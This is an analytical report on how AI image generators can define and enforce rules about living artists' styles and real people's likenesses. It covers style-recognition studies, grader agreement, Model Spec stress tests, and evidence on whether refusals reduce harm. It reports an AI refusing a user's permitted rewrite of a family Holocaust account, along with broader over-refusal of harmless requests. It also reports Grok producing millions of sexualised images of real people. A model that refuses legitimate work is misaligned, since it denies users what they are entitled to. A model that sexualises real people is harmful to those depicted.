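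None of the rules deals properly with a request that describes a style without naming the artist. A user who asks for a harbour at dusk in flat planes of violet may want the look of a living painter who works that way, or may never have heard of her. OpenAI's 2025 wording depends on what the user is attempting, which isn't clear from this request. The DALL·E 3 instructions had ChatGPT write such descriptions, so they plainly allowed them. To restrict these requests without restricting violet harbours in general, a developer would have to look at the finished picture and decide whether it is in her style.

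### Recognising a style from many works

Software can define an artist's style fairly well, given enough of the artist's work. Moayeri and colleagues defined a style as a set of elements that often occur together across an artist's works, even if individual works differ a lot. They reasoned that if a program can identify who made a group of paintings it wasn't trained on, that painter must have a recognisable style. Their software, ArtSavant, used about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists, with at least 100 by each. They trained a classifier on 80% of the paintings and tested it on the rest.

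The classifier identified the right artist for 72.8% of individual paintings. For 89.3% of the artists, it correctly attributed at least half of their test paintings, which was the researchers' threshold for recognising an artist.

Describing the styles in words was harder. A second method in ArtSavant labelled each painting with terms from a vocabulary of 260 and looked for combinations that only one artist used. It identified 61.6% of the artists. In the collection, only the French painter Gustave Loiseau had the combination of landscape, simple colours and an impressionistic manner. That description fits a good deal of French painting from around 1900, so a developer could hardly use it as a rule for protecting Loiseau. The labels are also open to disagreement. When three people judged whether a label suited a painting, all three gave the same answer only 51% of the time.

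Moayeri and colleagues also asked three image models, including two early versions of Stable Diffusion, for paintings by these artists. When the classifier was given all the images a model had generated for an artist, it recognised 20.2% of the artists, averaged over the models. When given a single image, it recognised the intended artist only about a quarter of the time. It recognised some artists more often, including Monet, Van Gogh and two living artists, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

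The 20.2% doesn't measure the share of artists who need protection, because a failure to match can mean either that the image model imitated the artist badly or that the classifier missed a good imitation, and the test can't separate the two. The image models are also several generations old.

Later work still relies on sets of pictures. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ArtBulb, a system for judging whether someone's AI-generated pictures have a distinctive style. It generates more images from the user's prompts, then tests whether they resemble one another and differ from the work of human artists. The reference collection covers 2,785 artists, including film, game and children's book illustrators, who are more like the people complaining about AI than WikiArt's painters are.

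But the researchers had to choose the cutoffs on their similarity scale. The typical distance between two pictures in one style may be as large as 0.60, while a picture needs to be only 0.25 away from any human artist's work to count as different. A picture could therefore be much closer to a human artist's painting than to the others in its own set and still count as different. These cutoffs may work well enough for sorting pictures, but they don't establish where one style ends and another begins.

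### Recognising a style from one picture

*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) set a task closer to what an output check would do. Given one generated picture, a program had to identify the artist named in the request. Websites that forbid such pictures face the same problem, because they usually don't have the request.

The researchers assembled 1.95 million images using the names of 110 artists. They trained the programs on 100 of the names and held back the other ten to test them on unfamiliar artists. Simple requests contained only a subject and an artist's name, while complex ones came from Midjourney users and often included other styles and several adjectives.

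The table gives the accuracy of three methods on images from SDXL, an open-weight model. CSD (Contrastive Style Descriptor) represents each picture's style as a list of numbers and finds the known picture with the most similar style. The prototype network compares a picture with an average of each artist's real works. The standard classifier can only name artists it was trained on.

| Method | 100 known artists, simple | 100 known artists, complex | 10 unseen artists, simple | 10 unseen artists, complex |
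|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CSD | 66.4% | 30.1% | 84.6% | 44.4% |
| Prototype network | 74.9% | 40.3% | 75.5% | 57.7% |
| Standard classifier | 76.4% | 40.7% | – | – |

These results are far better than guessing, but the best method still missed about six in ten known artists when the request was complex. The unseen artists look easier only because the program chose from ten names instead of 100. It needed example pictures even for them, so it could not have recognised an artist it had no information about. On images from another model, PixArt-Σ, the best result for unseen artists and complex requests was 14.9%, barely above chance.

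Some of these errors don't matter much for a living-artist rule. Su and colleagues found that an artist's name changes the picture less when the request is complex, so some of the unrecognised pictures probably looked little like the artist's work. They would still violate a rule against attempting to imitate the style, but many wouldn't violate a rule against only convincing imitations.

Requests that name several artists make this worse. In a sample of 10,000 Midjourney requests, 14.7% named one artist and 10.8% named more than one. Each additional name changed the picture less than the one before. None of the four rules covers a blend of one living painter's style with those of three dead ones. A name filter can refuse any request that includes a listed artist, but the picture may show no visible trace of the living painter's style.

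The researchers also tested whether programs could identify pictures made from requests that named an artist outside the public domain. They treated artists as being in the public domain starting 95 years after their death. The prototype network was right 91.2% of the time on simple requests and 74.3% of the time on complex ones. On complex requests, about three in ten of the pictures it flagged had used a public-domain artist's name. This was the study's closest test of a copyright-term rule, and it covered only the 100 artists the network had trained on.

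A developer has some advantages over these researchers. It can train a check on its own model's images, which matters because training on one model's pictures didn't help with another's. It also has the text of the request, but when that text names an artist, a prompt check can usually handle it. An output check is most useful when the request names no artist, and then it has to rely on the picture.

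### Painters who share a tradition

Painters from one school can look so similar that a program can't keep them apart. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested this with CSD on 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists. CSD gives any two pictures a similarity score, which is higher when their styles are closer. For each artist, Frochte calculated a gap:

g = w − c

The gap g is w − c, where w is the median similarity between pairs of the artist's own works and c is the median similarity between the artist's works and those of the closest rival. If g is negative, the artist's pictures tend to resemble the rival's more than they resemble one another. The Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan has a w of 0.289. His closest rival is Ivan Shishkin, who also painted Russian forests, and c for that pair is 0.319, so Levitan's gap is −0.030.

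The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists. Frochte points out that this need not be an error in the score, because two painters of one school can look very similar to people too. But it makes a high score for Levitan poor evidence that a picture imitates him in particular. The same problem appeared in generated images, where the score ranked the intended artist first in 88 of 95 images for four artists with positive gaps, but in 1 of 92 for four with negative gaps.

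The problem also gets worse as the list of artists grows, since each added artist may be a closer match for someone already on it. In the largest collection, the gap was negative for 11.3% of artists when Frochte compared 89 at a time, and for 39.4% when all 1,639 were compared. Negative gaps were about twice as common among artists from a single style category as among artists spread over ten. Correcting for crowded groups of artists helped, but on a related measure 18.2% of the 1,639 still had a negative gap.

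*Style or Signature?* (Ashton, 2026) found that identifying a painter by style is harder in some movements than in others. A program compared 320 paintings by 32 artists and guessed who painted each one from the five most similar works. It was right for 24% of the Cubist paintings, 40% of the Impressionist ones and 71% of the Abstract Expressionist ones. With the painter's other works excluded, it still placed 80% of the Cubist paintings and 90% of the Impressionist ones in the right movement. The test was small and the method simple, but it suggests that a check meant to protect one painter in a close-knit tradition may mostly detect the tradition.

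If a developer tries to block pictures that look like the work of the painter of violet harbours, the check will probably also block pictures that look like her late teacher's work, which the rule allows, and pictures that look like her students' work. One of those students, also a living artist, might be using the tool to try out variations on her own paintings. The check would make fewer of these mistakes with more distinctive painters, so the rule would work worst for artists who paint much as their colleagues do.

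Protecting more artists adds wrongful blocks, much as adding another check does. If the check compares each picture with *n* artists, and wrongly matches it to any one of them with probability *f*, the chance of at least one wrongful match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If mistakes were independent, a list of 1,000 artists with an error rate of one in 1,000 for each would match about 63% of innocent pictures to at least one artist. Keeping wrongful blocks to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 per artist. But the mistakes would overlap, because a picture that resembles one Impressionist probably resembles several. That would lower the share of pictures wrongly blocked, but it would also concentrate the wrongful blocks on the most popular traditions.

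On this evidence, a developer can define a living-artist rule well enough for requests that name someone, provided it decides in advance how to treat studios, pseudonyms and recent deaths. It can't yet extend the rule to finished pictures by adding an output check that blocks individual images.

A style check might do better by looking at many pictures together. If one account makes several hundred images, the check could judge each one and take a vote, much as ArtSavant does with an artist's works. This would also suit a harm that builds up over many imitations. Nobody seems to have tested such a check on a deployed system. It would act only after the user had made many of the pictures, and it would still have trouble telling apart painters whose styles are as close as Levitan's and Shishkin's.

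## Whether rules about real people can be written so that a model learns them

A public figure's face is easier to define than an artist's style. A senator, for example, is one identifiable person with thousands of published photographs, so most people would agree on whether a picture shows the senator. They would agree much less about which pictures of the senator a system should refuse. Developers train models and checks on these judgements, so the models can learn the disagreements along with the rule.

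### Cases a rule has to settle

OpenAI's current usage policies do not define a public figure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses the term in a privacy rule that lets the assistant give out a public official's office telephone number but not a personal one. A rule for images could protect officials' privacy in the same way, allowing a picture of a senator at a podium but not an invented picture of the senator in a hospital bed.

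A developer could define public figures by the office they hold, which is easy to check but leaves out singers and billionaires. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang avoided a definition by offering the opt-out to anyone OpenAI's models could depict. Who counts as public then depends on the training data, so Zohran Mamdani, whom two systems in the Tow Center's test drew inaccurately, might not have qualified. The group of people who qualify also changes whenever the company releases a new model.

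In American defamation law, courts since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) have treated some people as public figures only in connection with a particular controversy. This category would suit a crime victim who was in the news for a month, but anyone labeling a picture of the victim would have to know what the controversy was and whether the picture concerned it.

When people share a name or a face, the developer has to decide whether the rule protects the person the user meant or the person viewers will recognise. A man might ask for a portrait of his father, who looks like a senator. A rule based on the user's intent would allow that portrait, as well as a picture of an ordinary John Smith. But it would also allow the accidental likenesses in the early DALL·E 3 trial, which could mislead viewers as much as deliberate ones. If the aim is to prevent deception, the rule probably has to give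 more weight to whom viewers will recognise.

Rules about dead people are even harder to write. OpenAI told Bloomberg that some users had made "disrespectful depictions" of Martin Luther King Jr. PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* describes two of the videos. In one, King makes monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, which almost any grader would call a racist insult. In the other, he fights Malcolm X, and graders could reasonably disagree about whether that is disrespectful or just a silly joke about two rivals. OpenAI avoided defining "disrespectful" by letting King's estate decide, but a model would still need a rule for dead people who have no estate.

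OpenAI's 2025 rule on minors covers photorealistic images of public figures who are under 18. It doesn't settle whether a model should depict a famous adult actor as she looked at age ten, because she is an adult but the picture would show a child. OpenAI treats photographs as pictures of children when it is unsure of the person's age, which suggests that it would refuse. It also forbids "shaming or otherwise stigmatizing the body type or appearance of minors", which could cover a cruel cartoon as well as a photograph.

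Jang acknowledged that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can blur together. A realistic joke picture of the senator asleep during a debate is a smear to anyone who doesn't know it was invented. The fine-art exception that tong-118 proposed would settle many such cases by allowing paintings, but some paintings pass for photographs, and filters make many photographs look painted. Realism is a matter of degree, so the developer has to choose a cut-off and show graders examples from both sides of it.

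### What OpenAI's wording leaves open

The closest thing to a general likeness rule in OpenAI's usage policies forbids using a person's likeness, "including their photorealistic image or voice", without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. To apply it, a grader has to decide whether the picture shows that person, whether the person consented, and whether the picture could confuse anyone about whether it is real.

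A model can't tell from a picture whether the person shown consented to its use, and it usually can't tell from the request either. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to assume that users have permission to transform the sensitive material they supply. The company's service terms require express consent before anyone uploads a picture to reproduce a person's likeness, but a model that applies the same assumption to photographs will assume that this consent was given.

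The third question depends heavily on the word "could", because almost any realistic picture could confuse somebody. A strict reading of the rule would forbid the teacher's plain portrait of the senator at a desk, which OpenAI's 2025 policy on public figures allows.

OpenAI has published no single definition of a permitted depiction, but its rules since 2025, taken together, suggest roughly that the system may depict an adult public figure who has not opted out, as long as the picture contains no forbidden sexual, violent or hateful material and is unlikely to be mistaken for a record of a real event. Graders will disagree mainly about the last condition.

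The Model Spec adds little about pictures. Its rule on creators requires the assistant to respect their work and "their intellectual property rights". The examples are a request for song lyrics and a request to get around a news site's paywall, neither of which involves an image or a style. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update to the Spec on 18 August, but none of the listed changes concerns likenesses or artists' styles.

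OpenAI's documents can also support different answers to the same request. In one of the Spec's examples, the assistant should write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election, as long as it doesn't target a particular group. The usage policies forbid political campaigning, a ban the Spec itself mentions. If a user asks for a poster of the senator above a flattering slogan, a grader who follows the Spec's example would allow it, but one who follows the usage policies might not. OpenAI can fairly reply that the Spec guides the model and the policies bind the user, but whoever labels the poster for training still has to pick one answer.

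The rules on creators and privacy are both "root" rules, which no user can override. When two root rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction." For an image request, that presumably means the user gets no picture when OpenAI has not settled how two such rules fit together.

### From a written rule to a trained model

Publishing a rule doesn't change what a model does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models.

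OpenAI starts by writing short example requests, often close to the edge of a rule, and usually pairs each with an answer that follows the rule and another that breaks it. To illustrate its rule against judging users, it contrasts a straightforward business plan for a tobacco company with an answer that first raises ethical objections. For likenesses, a useful pair would show the senator asleep during the same debate, once as a newspaper cartoon and once as a press photograph. The pictures would differ only in realism, so a grader could see that the rule depends on it.

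A developer then needs many more labeled cases than a public document can hold. People or models can write the labels, or people can review labels that models have written. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a mixture of model generation and expert review for the requests OpenAI uses to test compliance.

The labels then have to shape the chat model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that takes most of its judgements from models. A model first answers a set of difficult requests. A copy of it criticises each answer against a randomly chosen rule, the original model revises the answer, and the developer trains a new model on the revisions. Next, a judge model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a rule. Those choices become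 the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If the judge applies "likeness" only to faces, the trained model will probably learn that a recognisable voice or tattoo doesn't count.

OpenAI uses a related technique called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about the written rules before it answers. The company warns that a model can still give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might learn to refuse realistic fakes of politicians because they show politicians. It would pass any test that used only realistic fakes, but it would also refuse the teacher's cartoon.

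The output check has changed more than the chat model's training. In 2023, OpenAI's classifier for sexual images combined CLIP, an existing model that turns a picture into numbers, with a small model that turned those numbers into a score. It could learn the rule only from labelled pictures, so OpenAI would have needed to show it many medical drawings to make an exception for them. The monitor in ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a model OpenAI trained "to reason about content policies."

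A monitor like this can apply a written exception, such as one for obvious satire. It can also assess the request and the picture together, which matters for the father who looks like the senator. But it still needs a policy that settles such cases. OpenAI's system cards do not include the text of the policy the monitor applies, so outsiders can't check whether that policy settles them.

### Rules about topics and rules about outcomes

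A rule about topics, such as "no politicians", makes images easy to label because the grader only has to know who is in the picture. A rule about outcomes, such as "no image likely to deceive", fits the harm better, for the reasons given by people who favour allowing images of named people, but the grader has to predict whether an image will deceive viewers. The table applies both rules to five requests.

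| Request | "No politicians" | "No image likely to deceive" |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of the senator arguing with Lincoln | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Realistic portrait of the senator at a desk | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Realistic photograph of the senator taking a bribe | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Realistic photograph of the senator shaking a contractor's hand | Forbidden | Graders would disagree |
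| Realistic photograph of an unknown person stuffing a ballot box | Allowed | Forbidden |

The topic rule gives a clear answer in all five rows, but at least two of those answers are bad, since it forbids the cartoon and allows the faked ballot fraud. The outcome rule gives better answers, but its labels are less certain.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it tests its safeguards, moving from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" to an "outcome-based evaluation of real harmful-output risk". The grader now assesses whether an image is likely to do harm rather than which forbidden category it fits. In September, OpenAI added that it had studied how harms appear in actual use. The changelog for its usage policies records an earlier move to "an outcomes-based approach" in October 2022, alongside a change in how it reviewed developers' apps.

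Outsiders can't easily tell how much the 2026 change affected likenesses. OpenAI has not published the questions its graders answer, and it still sorted the September results into categories such as "political" and "abuse". A faked picture of the senator could fit either of those or the "other" category, where OpenAI puts fabricated depictions of real people.

Luxi He and colleagues point out that lawmakers face the same choice between rigid rules, which are predictable but adapt badly to new situations, and broad standards, which adapt well but leave more room for misreading. Broad standards work in court because judges explain their decisions, higher courts correct them, and later judges follow precedent. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions they think are wrong, but its policies don't describe a system of precedent that would make the next grader judge a similar picture the same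 way.

A developer can get some of the benefit of both kinds of rule by breaking the outcome into smaller questions. Is a real person recognisable? Does the picture look like a photograph? Does it show an event that didn't happen? Would the event damage the person if viewers believed it? An invented handshake with a contractor would get a clear yes to the first three. Graders would still disagree about the last, but they would know where they disagreed.

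### What happened when the labels were wrong

OpenAI's work on DALL·E 3 shows that poor labels can mislead a classifier even when the rule is fairly easy to state. The company needed labelled pictures to train its image classifier for sexual content, and checking them all by hand would have taken too long. So it ran users' requests through a text classifier and gave each picture the label of its request. But a request that looked unsafe could still produce a harmless picture, which then went into the training data labelled "unsafe".

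OpenAI measured the result with AUC, the percentage chance that the classifier scores a random sexual image higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect classifier 100. Each row of the table adds one change to the version above it.

| Version | Score on real user data | Score on red-team data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels taken mainly from requests | 63.7 | 98.4 |
| Better training settings | 73.9 | 99.3 |
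| Labels cleaned with another image classifier | 81.1 | 99.1 |
| More cleaned data | 82.6 | 98.8 |
| Added cut-and-paste pictures | 85.1 | 98.8 |

To clean the labels, OpenAI ran the pictures through a Microsoft service that estimates how likely an image is to be sexual. It found the service's yes-or-no classifications unreliable, so it chose a better cut-off using human checks of a sample of 1,024 pictures. This raised the score on real user data by 7.2 points. On another test, it reduced the share of harmless pictures wrongly flagged from 16.9% to 9.6%, while the share of sexual images caught hardly changed.

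OpenAI made the cut-and-paste pictures by covering a fifth of a harmless picture with a sexual one, to teach the classifier to notice sexual content in small areas. It also made versions with a harmless picture pasted in the same place, because otherwise the classifier might have learned to detect pasting instead.

Cleaning the labels produced only part of the 21.4-point improvement. Better training settings added 10.2 points, though the size of each gain depends partly on the order in which OpenAI made the changes. The red-team scores may be the more useful warning, since the first version scored 98.4 on the red team's pictures and only 63.7 on pictures from real users. A developer who tested only on the red team's pictures would have had no reason to suspect the labels.

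This shortcut would cause more errors in labels for real people. A request that names a little-known politician may produce a stranger's face, and a request that names nobody may produce a senator. OpenAI could correct its labels for sexual images because people can usually tell whether a picture is sexual by looking at it. But looking at a picture of a senator shaking hands doesn't show whether it will deceive anyone, so there is no equally good source of corrections.

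### Measuring disagreement between graders

Suppose two people grade 200 requests for pictures of public figures. They agree on 85% of them, and each forbids 20%.

| | Second grader forbids | Second grader allows |
|---|---|---|
| First grader forbids | 25 | 15 |
| First grader allows | 15 | 145 |

Agreement of 85% sounds good, but the graders would often agree even if they paid no attention to the requests, because both allow most of them. If each forbade a random 20%, both would forbid 4% of the requests and both would allow 64%. Their chance agreement is therefore

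0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.68

Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

They have covered only about half of the distance. Of the 40 requests the first grader forbids, the second forbids only 25.

The graders' disagreement limits any model trained on their labels. If a model copied the first grader perfectly and the second grader tested it, the model would appear to catch 62.5% of forbidden requests and to wrongly block about 9% of permitted ones (15 of 160). The developer might respond by training the model more, though it has already learned all it can from the first grader's labels.

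If the developer instead splits the labelling between the two graders, the training data will contain similar requests with opposite labels. The model will tend to give these requests middling scores, so the threshold the developer chooses will determine whether the system refuses nearly all of them or almost none. More labels from the same graders won't help, because they disagree about the rule. The disputed requests are also likely to include the ones people care about most, such as realistic satire.

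OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 relied on the consensus of ten judgements from one grader. Repeating the judgement removes most random errors. For example, if consensus means a majority, the grader judges an ordinary image correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, then at least six of the ten judgements will be right for about 97% of such images.

Suppose the policy's wording misleads the grader about a certain kind of image, perhaps harmless-looking handshakes, so that it judges each one correctly only 20% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the majority of ten judgements will be wrong about 97% of the time. Repeating the judgement doesn't correct the error because the same model misreads the policy each time. OpenAI would need human reviewers or differently trained graders to find this kind of mistake.

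Taking a consensus also discards how close the vote was. Votes of ten to zero and six to four produce the same label, although the second suggests an unclear rule or a borderline picture. If OpenAI published how often its grader's votes split for each policy, outsiders could see which policies were hard to apply.

### Studies of rulebooks for text models

Two studies from 2025 suggest that models often disagree when they apply written rules. The larger one, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), looked for requests on which a rulebook gives poor guidance. Most of the researchers had ties to Anthropic, but they tested OpenAI's Model Spec because no other company had published one as detailed.

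The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had models write requests that forced a choice between two of them. They sent more than 300,000 of these requests to 12 language models. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Asking directly for a number gave unreliable scores, so the researchers had the scoring model first describe what an answer at each score would look like for that request, then match the answers to those descriptions. On more than 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially.

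Three of the 12 models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models followed the Spec. One judge, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five. All five failed on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction to assume that users mean well can conflict with the restrictions on risky information, so that both helping and refusing could count as a violation.

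The 9.7% figure is based on a majority vote among the judges. If one judge's objection is enough, it rises to 49.4%. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. The judges' Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same idea to more than two graders, was 0.42, lower than that of the two imaginary graders. Some of the apparent contradictions in the Spec may therefore be disagreements among the judges.

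One of those disagreements resembles the King case. A user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined out of respect for the story. One judge thought the refusal followed the Spec, because an assistant may push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Another thought it broke the Spec, because the user had supplied the text and wanted to share it with friends. Both judges had the complete Spec and could cite a passage from it.

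Zhang and colleagues also found rules that were too coarse. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused and only some suggested safer ways to stay protected, but the judges passed all the answers. A likeness rule could have the same problem. A refusal, a picture of an unnamed politician and a cartoon of the senator might all comply with it, although a satirist would care a great deal which one the system returned.

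He and colleagues tested rules individually. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude and asked five open-weight models whether real chatbot answers complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For a rule requiring answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one did so in more than 85% of cases.

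They measured disagreement with entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. With base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to tell the judges how to read the rule, using 12 strategies adapted from those lawyers use to interpret statutes. A narrow reading keeps to the text, while a broad reading follows the rule's purpose. For the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed the most, or close to it, when they had no such guidance, although some strategies helped much more than others.

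The choice of strategy would also matter for likenesses. A rule might ban "photorealistic" pictures of politicians to prevent deception. A system that reads the rule narrowly must refuse a lifelike picture of a senator riding a dinosaur. If it instead reads the rule broadly, according to its purpose, it may draw that picture but may have to refuse a painting detailed enough to pass for a photograph.

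The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues express the goal as finding the ruleset C that minimises

max D(s) + λΩ(C)

The first term is the disagreement in the worst scenario s. The second penalizes undesirable rulesets, such as ones that are too long or too far from the original, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the experiments, a model repeatedly revised rules to reduce disagreement among simulated readers, and the revised rules led to significantly more consistent judgements.

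Consistent rules aren't always good ones. "Refuse every picture of a politician" would produce almost no disagreement, so without the penalty this method could turn an outcome rule back into a topic rule. Someone still has to check whether the clearer rule allows the cartoon.

### How much of this applies to images

Both studies used only text, and neither tested a rule about likenesses. Zhang and colleagues also chose requests that force hard choices, so their results don't show how often a rulebook fails in ordinary use. A rule about realistic pictures of the senator is much more specific than one about humanity's benefit, and graders would probably agree on it more often. The models in both studies are also old. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its newer models follow the Spec better than older ones, though it tested the older ones partly against rules written after their release.

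Pictures add problems that text doesn't have, because graders have to recognise the person, judge how realistic the image is, and guess what caption somebody might put under it. A stronger model may get better at the first two, but it would still have to guess the caption, which doesn't exist yet. There seems to be no published study of how well graders agree on rules about images of real people, and OpenAI's system cards include no agreement figures. The general finding that capable judges with the same rulebook can reach opposite verdicts probably carries over to images, though the particular percentages probably don't.

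OpenAI has a reasonable standard for such rules. Given a realistic request, one reader should be able to write an answer that another reader would recognise as clearly inside or outside the rules, except in some marginal cases. The rules on sexual images of real people and on photorealistic images of famous children probably come close to meeting this standard. The rule about confusing authenticity doesn't, because the disputed cases include ordinary realistic portraits.

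Rewriting that rule would help, but some disagreement would remain, since people differ about when a joke becomes a smear. The developer then has to choose what the system does when its graders would disagree. In the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT responded to requests about election fraud by drawing a cartoon. That would work for the senator asleep during the debate, because a drawing keeps most of the joke and is unlikely to fool anyone. It would not solve the problem with showing King and Malcolm X fighting, because King's family could find a cartoon of the fight just as disrespectful.

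## Whether refusal reduces harm when other tools comply

A rule binds only the company that wrote it, even if every grader reads it the same way. If ChatGPT refuses to make a fake photograph of the senator taking a bribe, the user can try another tool.

People who defend refusals think most users won't bother. Many fakes start as an impulse, which may pass while the user looks for a second tool and learns to use it. Critics reply that a swindler has a reason to keep looking and a teacher who wants a cartoon doesn't, so refusals mostly stop harmless people. The disagreement comes down to the size of one term in a simple formula:

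harm prevented = R × h × (1 − s)

R is the number of requests the developer refuses, h is the share that would have produced a harmful picture, and s is the share of those harmful pictures that users get from another tool instead. Defenders of refusals expect s to be small, and critics expect it to be close to 1. A developer can count R, but can only guess at h and can't observe s.

To learn whether refusal reduces harm overall, researchers would have to count harmful pictures across many tools, before and after one of them started refusing to make them. If users simply moved, the other tools would gain about as many harmful pictures as the first one lost. A drop on the first tool alone wouldn't settle the question, because it would be expected whether users gave up or went elsewhere.

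### Refused pictures of candidates

OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the American election. OpenAI presented this figure as part of its work against deepfakes, but its rule at the time was to refuse images of any real person, so a request for a birthday card with a cartoon of Harris would have counted the same as a request for a faked arrest. The figure also counts requests rather than people, so someone who tried ten times may have added ten to it.

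If 1% of those requests would have led to a harmful picture, and half of those pictures were made elsewhere, the refusals prevented 1,250 harmful pictures. If the figures were 0.1% and 90%, the refusals prevented 25. Both sets of figures are invented, and OpenAI's count is compatible with either.

Users who were refused by one service could use another. StarryAI, the service that blocked nothing in the audit by Greene and colleagues, ran a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model. Nobody knows how many people switched services after a refusal.

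AI images seem to have mattered little in that election. In *‘Not the AI election’*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) reported that most viral misinformation used older methods, such as false claims in text and real videos taken out of context. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. In a Purdue University database of political deepfakes, satire was the most common purpose.

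Daniel Schiff, who worked on that database, partly credited the companies' precautions and new state laws. Other experts told Tuquero that people who wanted to mislead voters didn't need AI. The second explanation seems stronger, because a campaign determined to get fake photographs of Harris could probably have got them from a tool like StarryAI. Refusals may still have discouraged less determined people. They didn't stop people from using AI pictures of animals to illustrate the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Ohio. PolitiFact found that Meta AI easily made images that could support the story.

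Tests for the 2026 midterms cover what the tools would draw, but apparently no comparable account exists of how many AI images circulated or whether they misled anyone. Assuming that 2026 followed the same pattern as 2024 would be risky, because the images are more realistic and OpenAI's rule on public figures is looser.

### Grok before and after its limits

The Grok episode comes closer to a real test, because a tool with a huge audience had almost no limit on sexualised pictures of real people and then gained one. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted about 312,000 images from Grok's public account on X in the nine days before 31 December 2025. That day Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days the account posted more than 4.4 million images, and the article estimated that at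 least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

Other estimates vary with the method. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, a figure it extrapolated from 101 in a sample of 20,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the organisation didn't examine the requests, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented ones. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported one researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day.

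Undressing apps had existed for years by then, so one more tool would have changed little if everyone who wanted such pictures was already using those apps. But the reporters estimated that Grok posted several times as many sexualised images on an average day as the total number of videos on MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a still, but it is good evidence that easy access created much of the misuse. This supports the view that making such images harder to produce reduces misuse.

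xAI limited image-making to subscribers on 9 January and announced its block on revealing clothing on 14 January. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) has the most useful before-and-after comparison. The European non-profit found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images it collected from Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January, and in fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. The restriction to subscribers had also cut the number of images, so the public total fell further from its peak than the percentages suggest. Some of this may have happened without any limit, since crazes on social media fade. The timing also suggests that xAI had begun blocking requests before it announced the block.

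The abuse continued after the limits were introduced. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of them, a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. This figure can't be compared with AI Forensics' 53%, which counted scanty clothing on anyone, real or invented. The paper has no figure of its own from before the limits.

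Their 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the total, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. This pattern would be consistent with the limits having driven off casual users and left the committed ones, though requests may have been just as concentrated in December. X could also have prevented about a fifth of these cases by suspending nine accounts early enough, without improving its classifier.

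The main gap in the evidence is that we don't know where the other users went. The January limits applied to Grok's account on X, and Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still made sexual content in private. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch wrote that the problem on X "goes much further than Grok" (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, so researchers could compare the use of other undressing tools there with their use in neighbouring countries, but nobody seems to have done so.

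Even if every user had switched to a private tool, the limits would have prevented some of the harm. AI Forensics found that 95% of the messages calling on Grok were replies to other people's posts. A woman who had posted a photograph of herself could find the altered version directly beneath it, visible to her friends and colleagues. An altered picture kept in a private app would still violate her consent, but it wouldn't humiliate her in public.

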